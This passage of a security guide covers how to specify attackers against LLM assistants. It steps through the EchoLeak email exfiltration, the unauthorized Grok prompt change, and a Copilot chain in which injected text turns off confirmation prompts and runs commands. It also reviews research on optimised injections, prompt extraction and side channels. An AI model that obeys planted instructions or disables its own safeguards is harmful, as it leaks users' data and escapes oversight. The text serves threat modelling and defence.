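R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

R is the risk that the model proposes something forbidden, and q is the probability that the hostile content is still visible to the model. The chance of a violation is p_open when the content is visible and p_closed when it is not. A warning in the prompt may lower p_open but leaves q at 1. Deleting the content lowers q.

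Deletion is hard for the purchasing assistant, which has to read what suppliers write about their products, so a check after the model has made its choice is more promising. If the check misses at most a fraction r of the bad proposals, the risk of a bad order being placed is at most r × R. One such check would be a program that compares each order with the offers on file. It could also catch bad orders caused by the policy editor, as long as the console login doesn't include the right to switch the program off or change which offers it receives.

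### An outsider's email: EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research team that found it, needed no account at the target company. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send an employee an email.

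1. The outsider sent an email whose instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let it through.
2. The employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved part of the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace topics and repeated the instructions in each.
3. The model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive information from its context and put it into the web address of an image.
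4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter didn't recognise the format that the researchers had used.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that the browser was allowed to contact, and this service passed the request on to the researchers' server.

The attacker wanted to steal information rather than redirect an order, but was in a similar position to the supplier. Both can write one kind of outside content and must wait for someone to ask a question that retrieves it.

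*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the flaw's two official severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both records list the attack as needing no privileges and no user interaction. "No user interaction" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. They still had to ask Copilot a question, so a specification should list that question as a condition of the attack.

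Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to take any action. EchoLeak shows that an outsider's email was enough to get data out of a widely used product, but not how often such an attempt would succeed. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. This may well be right, but Aim Labs develops protection against such attacks and has an interest in the claim.

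A year after this fix, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another flaw of the same general type, which an "unauthorized attacker" could also exploit over a network.

Such an attack can leave few traces at the victim's company. In EchoLeak, a Microsoft service fetched the stolen data on Copilot's behalf (*EchoLeak*, 2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers a similar attack, ShadowLeak, which hid an instruction for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in an email. ShadowLeak's request came from the provider's servers, so the company's browser and device logs might not have shown it.

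### A change to the policy: Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, but did not name the person responsible.

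The public register's description of EchoLeak, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, also uses the word "unauthorized", but in a different sense. The EchoLeak attacker had no rights in the system, whereas the person who changed Grok's prompt could evidently write to it and lacked only permission to make that change. A specification should avoid the word or state which sense applies.

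The Grok case closely matches the policy editor's column. Nobody had to plant a document, and users received the replies without asking about the topic. The change was easy to spot because the replies were out of place. A subtle preference for one supplier could go unnoticed for much longer, since each order would look normal.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock. These measures limit who can change the policy and help people notice a bad change. They would do nothing against a hostile web page. The case also shows why "changes require review" is not enough for the control field. xAI had a review process, and the assessor has to find out whether someone with write access can go around it.

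### Positions in between

Many attackers are neither outsiders with a page nor administrators. The authority column in this table follows OpenAI's ranking.

| Position | What they can write | Authority of the text | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (a buyer) | Their own requests | User | Their own |
| Tool or skill publisher | Tool descriptions or working instructions | Depends on the message that carries the text; may be developer level | All tasks that load the tool or skill |
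| Writer to memory | Stored notes | None if the application marks them as untrusted; otherwise that of the message that carries them | Tasks that bring up the note |
| Application developer | The code that assembles the context and checks actions | Developer; also decides how everyone else's text arrives | All |

A buyer who wants to favour a supplier can tell the assistant to order from it, so they may not need to attack anything. They become an attacker when they try to get around a policy rule, such as a requirement to obtain three offers.

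Tool publishers are easy to underestimate. OpenAI explains that a system or developer message lists the available tools with some documentation for each. An outside company's tool description can therefore appear in a high-authority message. The publisher still needs an administrator to install the tool, and the specification should list this as a condition.

Narisetty and colleagues count stored memory as untrusted, but that only helps if the application tracks where each note came from. They mention that the deployed form of FIDES, a defence that labels data by origin, treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten. A note based on a supplier's page could therefore become trusted without anyone editing the policy.

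The application developer has more power than the policy editor, because they can also change the checks outside the model. In a large company, several teams may share this power. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that business product owners and developers maintain skills, while platform and governance teams maintain the software that decides what an agent may run. Although this is a proposal and not a survey of real companies, it is a good reason to ask which team's login the attacker has, because "an insider" could mean someone on any of these teams.

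### When content changes the settings

An attacker can sometimes move from one position to another. If an agent can write to its own settings, someone who controls only a piece of content may get the agent to change them. CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, is an example. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described it in August 2025, the month Microsoft released a fix.

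| Step | Whose rights it uses | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker puts instructions in a source file, web page or other text | The attacker's | The attacker can write to something that a programmer will have Copilot read |
| 2. The programmer asks Copilot for help, and the text enters the context | The programmer's | The task involves that text |
| 3. Copilot follows the instructions and edits the project's settings file | Copilot's | The model obeys, and Copilot can write to the file without asking |
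| 4. The new setting turns off the requests for confirmation | The editing program's | The program applies the setting without further approval |
| 5. Copilot runs a command on the programmer's computer | The programmer's | The model obeys again, and nothing else blocks the command |

At step 1, the attacker has no access to the policy. After step 4, they have influenced one part of it, the setting that decides whether Copilot must ask before it acts. They haven't gained the right to edit Copilot's system prompt or other programmers' settings. The specification should therefore name the setting and the project it applies to, because "the attacker gains policy access" would overstate their access.

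The Biba model, which dates from the 1970s and which Narisetty and colleagues use to compare defences, lowers a program's trust level when it reads untrusted data and bars it from writing to anything above that level. An agent that has just read a stranger's text should therefore not be able to change the settings that limit it. OpenAI lists self-modification among the high-risk activities that its models must avoid unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them. That rule depends on the model's training, whereas a file permission that stops the agent from writing to its settings works even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

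The supplier in the running example can't follow Copilot's route because the purchasing assistant can't write to the console, so the chain fails at step 3. Two other routes are worth checking. A false note in memory might act like a standing instruction in later tasks. The assistant might also email the administrator to suggest the supplier as a preferred source, but a person would have to agree before the policy changed. If the company later gives the assistant a tool for updating its own list of suppliers, the assessor has to go through the chain again.

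The supplier's specification should therefore start with the right to edit a page, and add influence over a setting only if a test demonstrates every step from the page to the setting. Suppose a hostile page gets the confirmation setting switched off in 2 of 100 attempts, and the harmful action follows in 90 of 100 runs once it is off. An attacker who starts with the page would then succeed about 1.8% of the time. A tester who switches the setting off by hand before starting would report 90%, which is the rate for an attacker who already controls that setting.

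## Stating what the attacker knows and what the attacker can observe

The labels white-box and black-box work for a single component, such as a model, where the attacker either has the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or doesn't. For a whole assistant, the labels leave out most of what a reader needs to know about the attacker.

Suppose two suppliers without access to the model's weights want to influence the purchasing assistant. One has hired a former employee of the buyer's company, who remembers the system policy and the questions buyers ask every Monday. The other has only heard that the company uses an assistant. Both are black-box attackers, but the first can write a much better-targeted page. The term "black-box" also doesn't specify whether the attacker sees every reply or none.

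### Knowledge of each component

The knowledge field needs one entry per component, because an attacker can learn about one without learning about the rest. For example, a company may name its model provider in a press release but keep its policy secret.

| Component | What to state | Example: the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, the family or neither; whether the attacker has the weights | Can guess the family from the assistant's emails; has no weights |
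| System policy | The full text, the gist or nothing | Has not seen it; assumes that it favours low prices |
| Tools | Their names, input formats and effects | Knows that the assistant can send email and place orders |
| Retriever (the part that finds and ranks passages) | How it splits, ranks and selects text | Does not know the ranking method or the 300-word limit |
| Data format | How the system marks where one item ends and the next begins | Does not know it |
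| Defence | Which checks exist and how they decide | Does not know whether there are any |

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Its attack program, SAVOR, derives general advice from earlier attempts and uses it to write new attacks. When SAVOR had practised against the defence it later faced, it succeeded in 76.0% of cases on one benchmark and 83.3% on another. When it had practised against a different defence, the rates were 72.5% and 68.3%, which is 3.5 and 15 percentage points lower. These figures come from single runs, and both defences only changed the prompt, so the difference could be quite different for a check outside the model.

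Knowledge of the particular task and its data needs separate entries from knowledge of the assistant's design. An attacker who has the complete design may still not know what a buyer will ask, which other offers the assistant will retrieve, or what its memory contains. The buyer's colleague may know the exact question but nothing about the software.

### Testing model access and task knowledge separately

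*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) varied these two kinds of knowledge independently. It used five ordinary user tasks and four malicious tasks from each of the four applications in the AgentDojo benchmark (office, banking, travel and workplace chat). Pairing every user task with every malicious task in the same application gave 80 pairs. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the malicious action, which a program checked by inspecting the application afterwards. The agents had no added defences, and every attacker knew the agents' general design, including the prompt templates and tool descriptions.

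The white-box method was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It puts 15 tokens, or short chunks of text, on each side of a plain statement of the attacker's goal. At each of 800 steps, it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a change to each token would affect the output, to find promising replacements. It tests 256 candidates and keeps the best. Formally, it looks for

x* = arg max P(y | C(f, x))

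where x is the attacker's text, f is everything else in the context, and C places x inside the retrieved content. The target y is a reply that the attacker wants, such as a sentence in which the agent agrees to delete a file.

The black-box method, TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), needs no gradients. A language model writes candidate injections, the program runs the agent on each, and another model scores the response from 1 to 10. The program keeps the best candidates, and the writing model revises them using the score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls. This attacker cannot see inside the target model but can observe almost everything the agent does.

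When the attacker knew the task, they optimised the text for one specific pair, including details such as file names and email addresses. If the task was unknown, they had to find wording that would work around any goal, so they optimised the average result over 18 practice pairs from three of the applications.

| Target and method | Known task | Unknown task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (a small open model), TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |
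| Qwen3-4B, GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5, TAP | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5, GCG attacks prepared on small open models | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The researchers optimised each attack four times and ran each result six times, so the table shows averages over many runs. For 30% of the task pairs, at least one of the four unknown-task attacks worked on GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, compared with about 14% for known-task attacks. Each of the four optimisations included its own series of trials, so these figures are not an attacker's chances of success in four tries.

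Not knowing the task reduced the attacker's success surprisingly little. Hofer and colleagues explain that the agent's context already contains the tool descriptions and the user's data, so the injected text can get the agent to use them without describing them. But the attacker knew what kind of application to expect, and some of the practice tasks also appeared in the test. On the travel application, which the practice pairs left out, TAP kept most of its success against Qwen3-4B but dropped to 0% against GPT-5. A specification should therefore state whether the attacker knows the exact task, only the kind of task, or neither.

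### Why access to the weights did not produce a stronger attack

The table compares methods, not attackers. The method that uses the model's weights did only about half as well as TAP, which doesn't need them, but anyone with the weights can also run the model and use TAP on it. The best rate for a white-box attacker on Qwen3-4B is therefore at least 45.2%. Likewise, knowing the task can't make an attacker weaker.

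GCG's gradients were of little use. When the researchers chose replacement tokens at random in the chat and office applications, the success rate was about 33%, compared with about 25% with gradients. They think success depends on the tokens so irregularly that following the gradient rarely helps much. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences, had also found gradient methods the least effective.

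GCG was also slow, taking about 21.9 hours on a high-end chip to run one optimisation for unknown tasks, whereas TAP took 2.4 hours. A GCG attacker with far more computing time might do better, so the result holds only for budgets of roughly this size.

TAP could also write meaningful text, whereas GCG mostly surrounded the goal with gibberish. TAP's text claimed authority, which often succeeded against Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 tended to ignore such text. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of the document the user had asked about or a step the user's task required.

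GPT-5 wrote the TAP attacks in the table. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the unknown-task rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, below GCG's 24.1%. The black-box method therefore beats GCG only if the attacker has a strong enough model to write the attacks, so the specification has to list which models the attacker can use.

An attacker who can't experiment on the target might prepare the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers. Hofer and colleagues tested this with 20 task pairs on which GCG had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B. The unknown-task attacks worked in 47.5% of runs on Qwen3-4B itself, 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B. The rate was 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Knowing the model's family can therefore help an attacker who doesn't know the exact version.

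The failure to transfer to GPT-5 offers limited reassurance because the replay test used only GCG attacks, all from one source model. AutoInject, a newer attack, reportedly produces text that transfers and works on several leading models. An assessor should not assume that an attacker who has only open models is harmless.

### How much knowledge to assume

Hofer and colleagues justify giving the attacker the full design by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographers' assumption that only the key is secret. Security engineers apply the principle widely because designs leak when employees change jobs, companies publish documentation, or outsiders experiment with the system.

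System prompts seem to leak easily. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries to get a model to reveal its system prompt. The agent chooses from 28 types of questions and conversational strategies, favouring the ones that have worked. It sees only the model's text and has 20 attempts per model. The researchers report success on all 41 commercial models they tested.

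That figure is probably too high. The researchers didn't have the real prompts for most of these models, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different approaches produced similar text. A model that kept inventing the same plausible instructions would pass this test. The researchers also found that 26.8% of the models named the wrong developer, which makes it doubtful that all the recovered text was genuine.

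The results were more convincing where Zheng and colleagues could check them. For one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the extracted prompt was very similar in meaning (0.94 on a scale where 1 is identical) to a copy that others had recovered from the published software. In tests on four leading models with known prompts, telling the model not to reveal its prompt lowered the quality of the extraction by only 6.0%. A prompt that also described the common extraction techniques lowered it by 18.4%. An operator should therefore not count on the prompt staying secret if the attacker can chat with the assistant. The supplier can't chat with it without a buyer's login or help from an insider.

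Other researchers object that academic work assumes unrealistically strong attackers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders can reach in their systems. It compared the answers with what researchers assume for six well-studied attacks, such as corrupting the training data or copying a model. All six attacks were relevant in practice, but researchers often let attackers change a larger share of the training data, or make more queries, than real systems allow. Companies usually either let outsiders query the model and see its output or gave them no access.

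The survey is only indirect evidence about assistants like the one in the running example. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Their conclusions also mainly concern the general public's access, and they acknowledge that real systems may be more exposed.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kerckhoffs's principle is about knowledge and the survey is mostly about access and budget. An assessor can assume that the supplier knows the whole design and still limit the supplier to ten edits of their own page.

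Assuming that the attacker fully knows the design shows whether a defence would still work after that design became public, which matters when choosing a defence that has to last for years. Assuming only what attackers realistically know is more useful for deciding what to fix first, because it shows how likely today's attackers are to succeed. If an assessor can run only one test and wants to make a claim about the defence, full knowledge of the design is the safer assumption.

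Testing both ways shows how much protection depends on secrecy. Suppose the supplier succeeds in 1% of attempts without seeing the system policy and in 20% after seeing it. The company would then have to guard the policy like a password and be ready to replace it after a leak. Rewriting a whole purchasing policy is harder than choosing a new key for a cipher. The random identifiers that protected ChatGPT Atlas from a planted review work somewhat like a key, because the attacker can know about the scheme without being able to predict the values.

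### What the attacker can observe

The observation field should state which of these kinds of feedback the attacker gets.

| What the attacker sees | What they can learn from it | Example: the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing; they must rely on what they already know | Does not apply, because orders and emails arrive |
| A success signal | Whether an attempt worked, but not why it failed | Sees orders, though some would have come anyway |
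| Full output | How the assistant responded, and often why an attempt failed | Sees emails addressed to it, but not the answers to buyers |
| Numerical scores | Whether a failed attempt came close | Sees none |
| Timing | When the assistant acted and how long it took | Sees only when orders and emails arrive |
| Visible refusals | Which actions a defence blocks | Sees none |
| Logs on the attacker's own server | Which of their pages the system requested, and when | Sees only the indexer's nightly visits |

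An attacker can have any combination of these, so the rows are not ranked from weak to strong. The supplier gets a success signal but not the full output, while a buyer who tests the assistant's limits gets the full output. When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5, it often replied with a request for more details. Such a reply would show an attacker what to add next time, whereas an attacker who saw only that no order had arrived would have to guess.

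### Returned probabilities as feedback

Numerical scores help the attacker because they show progress before any attempt succeeds. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attacks decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. A company might use one to decide which department should handle a complaint. The attacker can add text to one field, such as the complaint itself, and wants the model to give a particular wrong answer.

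The attack program builds the added text from up to four parts: an apparent end of the document, a claimed authority, a statement that the answer is already settled, and an instruction to give it. After each query, the program checks whether the wanted answer has become more probable. Vendors round the probabilities to two or four decimal places, so the wanted answer may stay at 0.00 even if its probability has risen slightly. The program then checks the leading answer instead. If that answer's probability drops from 0.97 to 0.91, for example, the change to the added text probably helped, even though the model still gives the right answer. An attacker who saw only the answer would have learned almost nothing from that query.

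Across seven models, Birur and colleagues got the wrong answer they wanted in 31.6% to 99.4% of the cases that the model had originally answered correctly, with a median of 17 to 72 queries per success. Nine fixed texts, used without search, succeeded on average in only 6.3% to 33.1% of cases.

This improvement can't be attributed to the probabilities alone, because the search also used text tailored to each case and many more queries. A search that used only the answers, with the same number of queries, would separate these effects, but the researchers say this comparison is still missing. Rounding to two decimal places was not enough to protect OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which gave the attacker's answer in 88.2% of cases.

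An attacker may be able to estimate probabilities that an interface hides. The ordinary chat interface for gpt-6-luna returns no probabilities, so the researchers asked each question nine times and estimated them from how often each answer appeared. The attack still worked in 76.5% of cases, a drop of 11.7 points. The chat interface also differs in its prompt and in other ways, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of hiding the probabilities. A specification that lets the attacker see only answers should also state whether they can repeat a query, because repeated answers allow a rough estimate of the probabilities.

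### Logs, timing and refusals

An attacker who sees none of the agent's output may still learn a lot from their own web server. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the requests that reach their site. The attacker doesn't know the user's question, but can place a link to the site in a page that the agent reads. The site offers references on different subjects, and the agent follows the one it needs for its task. The attacker then offers more specific references on that subject.

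When the site offered four references, the agent's choice revealed what it needed in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal, compared with 25% for guessing. The number of requests revealed this in 73.5% of such trials, their order in 67.9%, and their timing in 58.6%. From repeated choices, Liang and colleagues recovered the concepts in users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means finding every concept and adding no wrong ones. Four existing defences changed the score by less than 0.03, because the agent never sent any private text.

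An attacker with such a log starts without knowing the task but ends up knowing most of it, so "does not know the user's question" is true only at the start. The supplier does not get this information, because the purchasing assistant reads stored passages instead of visiting the supplier's site when a buyer asks a question. If the company let the assistant open supplier pages directly, the supplier could observe more with the same access and control.

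Timing and refusals can also reveal private information. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses software that checks mathematical proofs to work out which of 25 small example agents leak data, and to whom. An agent reveals a difference between two secrets if two runs have the same attacker input but look different to the attacker:

Act(run 1) = Act(run 2), but Obs(run 1) ≠ Obs(run 2)

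Act is what the attacker puts into the system, and Obs is what the attacker sees. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it allows could also occur in a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys outside text. An assistant whose job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore send it to an attacker and still count as relatively secure.

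Since Obs is part of the definition, the verdict on an agent can change when the attacker sees more. In one example, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tries to send a private value before the reply goes out. The check blocks the injected message unless the private value is identical to the approved text. Whether or not the two match, the attacker receives one message with the approved text, so an attacker who sees only messages learns nothing. But if they match, the message goes out one step early, and an attacker who can time the steps learns that they match.

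In another example, an injection calls an internal tool that the user's private settings may block. The attacker learns the setting if an error message shows the refusal, but learns nothing if refusals are invisible.

Dongol calls an attacker who sees messages and their order "event-level" and one who also sees timing "step-level". An "attacker with views" may also see refusals, or requests to a server that the attacker runs. The step-level definition can miss a leak that the event-level definition catches, even though its attacker also sees timing, because it compares only runs with the same number of steps. A specification should therefore list what the attacker sees instead of relying on the name of a level.

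These proofs cover only leaks. They wouldn't show whether a supplier can redirect an order, and they don't apply to agents in which the model chooses every tool call.

### Live feedback and practice on a copy

An attacker who gets no feedback from the real system may still have practised on a copy. The supplier could subscribe to the same assistant product, guess at the policy, index its competitors' public pages and test product descriptions on this copy without anyone at the buyer's company noticing. The copy's accuracy depends on what the supplier knows about the original, whereas live feedback can correct a wrong guess. The specification should therefore describe practice on a copy and feedback from the real system separately.

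SAVOR, the program that learns from earlier attempts, is an example of how much practice can help an attacker. It trained on other attack tools or goals, then had one attempt at each new case without feedback. Hou and colleagues compared it with IterInject, which uses feedback to refine its text and had up to five live queries per case. On a benchmark with simulated tools and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target, SAVOR succeeded in 80.3% of cases and IterInject in 58.5%. On a benchmark where the tools actually run, with GPT-5.4-mini as the target, the rates were 49.2% and 41.7%. These results come from single runs, and the researchers note that the design of the simulated benchmark inflates success rates.

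SAVOR's attacker knows the user's exact instruction before writing the text, an advantage that the description "one attempt and no feedback" leaves out. The supplier doesn't know the instruction, so it would be wrong to apply SAVOR's rates to the supplier just because neither of them sees the assistant's replies.

A copy also has to match more than the original's model. Birur and colleagues tuned texts on gpt-6-luna's probability interface and replayed them through its chat interface. The texts worked in 28.0% of cases, compared with 76.5% for texts tuned on the chat interface, although both interfaces reported the same model name. A copy of the purchasing assistant would need a similar retriever too, because a passage that ranks highly with one embedding model (which turns text into numbers for comparison) may not with another.

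The entry for a copy should state which components match the original, which the attacker has guessed, and what the attacker can observe in the copy. For the supplier, it could read: "The supplier can build a copy with the same product and public supplier pages, but with a guessed policy, an empty memory and invented questions. It can observe everything the copy does. On the live system, the supplier sees only the orders and emails it receives and the indexer's visits."

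## Setting the attacker's budget

The budget field needs a separate limit for each resource the attacker can run out of. A supplier that tries a thousand product descriptions on its own copy of the purchasing assistant, and then edits its real page once, has made a thousand queries but only one change that the buyer's company could notice. Another supplier might make all thousand changes on its real page. "A thousand attempts" describes both suppliers, although the second is far more likely to get caught.

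| Unit | When it limits the attacker | Example: the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the live system | Each attempt is slow, visible or hard to repeat | Ten page edits a month |
| Queries to a copy | The attack needs a long search, and the copy is accurate enough to be worth searching | 50,000 a month |
| Planted items | The attacker's content has to compete with other people's | Its own listed pages |
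| Money | The attacker pays for queries, accounts or advertising | $2,000 |
| Computation | The attacker runs or trains models on its own hardware | One office computer |
| Skilled hours | Automated search fails, and a person has to write the attack | One employee for a month |
| Risk of detection | Getting caught would cost more than the attack could gain | Stops if the buyer's company is likely to remove it from the list |

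Usually one or two of these limits constrain the attacker, who never reaches the others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve defences discussed earlier, notes that the gradient method GCG normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens of text. At ten page edits a month, the supplier would need more than 2,000 years to run that many queries on the live assistant. An attacker who has the weights of a similar model can run such a search in hours or days.

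A budget set in money should also include a number of queries, because prices change. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. An attacker with $1,000 for practice can therefore run about ten times as many queries against Haiku 5.5 as against Haiku 4.5.

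### What counts as one attempt

Suppose the supplier edits its page once, and the assistant retrieves the new passage for 40 buyers' questions before the next edit. This is one attempt if the assessor counts texts, and 40 if they count runs of the assistant. The specification should give both numbers. Each run is another chance for the same text to work, since a model can respond differently to the same input, but only a new text lets the supplier correct a mistake. An edit that the assistant never retrieves uses up part of the supplier's budget with no chance of success.

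The specification should also state whether the system is reset between runs. If the assistant stores a note about the supplier's page during one run, the next run isn't a separate trial of the same system. The attacker's practice, such as the trials behind each of Hofer and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5, also counts toward the budget but should be listed in its own row.

### The chance of at least one success

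Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 2%, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

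Real attempts are rarely independent, and published test results show how far off the formula can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 prompt injections from a public competition. Gray Swan selected the injections because they worked on several models. Anthropic gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The table also includes results for an older model, Opus 4.5, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

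| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, and rounding doesn't explain this. Even if the true one-attempt rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would predict 2.2% for 15 attempts.

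### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

The likeliest explanation is that 0.2% is an average over scenarios, some of which are much easier to attack than others. Here are two invented benchmarks with the same average:

- One scenario in ten is vulnerable, and each attempt on it has a 2% chance. Fifteen attempts break 26% of the vulnerable scenarios, which is 2.6% of all scenarios.
- One scenario in a hundred is vulnerable, and each attempt on it has a 20% chance. Fifteen attempts break 96% of the vulnerable scenarios, but that is only 1.0% of all scenarios.

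The reported 2.0% lies between these two. More attempts don't help against a scenario that never breaks, and they add nothing to the total once a scenario has broken. So if some scenarios break more easily than others, the result with more than one attempt is lower than the formula gives for their average.

A second test of Opus 5 shows this more directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface. When the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of these successes were in one scenario, although they would be expected to fall across roughly nine if the scenarios were equally difficult. The attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts on that one scenario, so an attacker who could choose it would have a better than even chance of succeeding within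 ten attempts.

Anthropic had also tested an earlier model, Opus 4.6, against adaptive attackers. On a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. But the 200-attempt figures are probably shares of 14 scenarios, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. In that case, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios even without safeguards, and 78.6% isn't the attacker's chance of success in any particular scenario.

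There is a version of the formula that doesn't assume independence:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

Here pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. When some scenarios are harder than others, pᵢ tends to fall, because each failure makes it more likely that the attacker is facing a hard one. For Opus 4.5, the chance was 4.7% on the first attempt, but the reported figures imply an average of about 0.65% for attempts 11 to 100. An attacker who learns from failures raises pᵢ. The one-attempt rate doesn't show which effect is stronger, so the tester has to measure success at the number of attempts that the specification allows.

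### Many targets and the risk of detection

Some attackers don't care which target they hit. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox has an assistant that falls for it 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect two successes. The average is the same if the assistants tend to fail together, but the attacker will then get nothing from most campaigns and a large number of victims from a few.

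Detection works against repetition. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + d)

With p = 2% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is 29%, compared with 87% for 100 attempts without any risk of detection. For the supplier, d depends on whether anyone compares orders with offers and whether the buyer's company then removes the supplier from the list. If nobody acts on an alert, the supplier can carry on, and d is effectively zero.

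### Fixed attacks and attackers who search

A limit of 200 attempts doesn't tell a tester how good each attempt is. Many researchers test a defence by replaying a fixed set of attacks that other people wrote for other systems. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know how defences would fare against an attacker who adapts to them and has plenty of computing power. They used four ways of searching for an attack:

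- Their gradient method belongs to the same family as GCG.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and receives a score for each, and training makes it more likely to propose attacks that score well.
- Their search method is a genetic algorithm, in which a language model suggests changes to the candidate attacks.
- For human testing, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

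Two of the twelve defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The stock attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the genetic algorithm succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

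One successful attack presented the malicious action as something the assistant had to do before it could complete the user's task, so repeating the task gave no protection. A third defence, RPO, uses an optimised prompt to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. Reinforcement learning beat it in 98% of cases, and even the gradient method beat it in 96%.

These results don't show what the supplier could achieve with ten page edits. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how few resources that would take, so they chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it in 24 hours. This standard is sensible for a defence that many companies will rely on, but it may be too strict for a single company deciding what to fix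 first, given the limits on queries that Grosse and colleagues found in industry.

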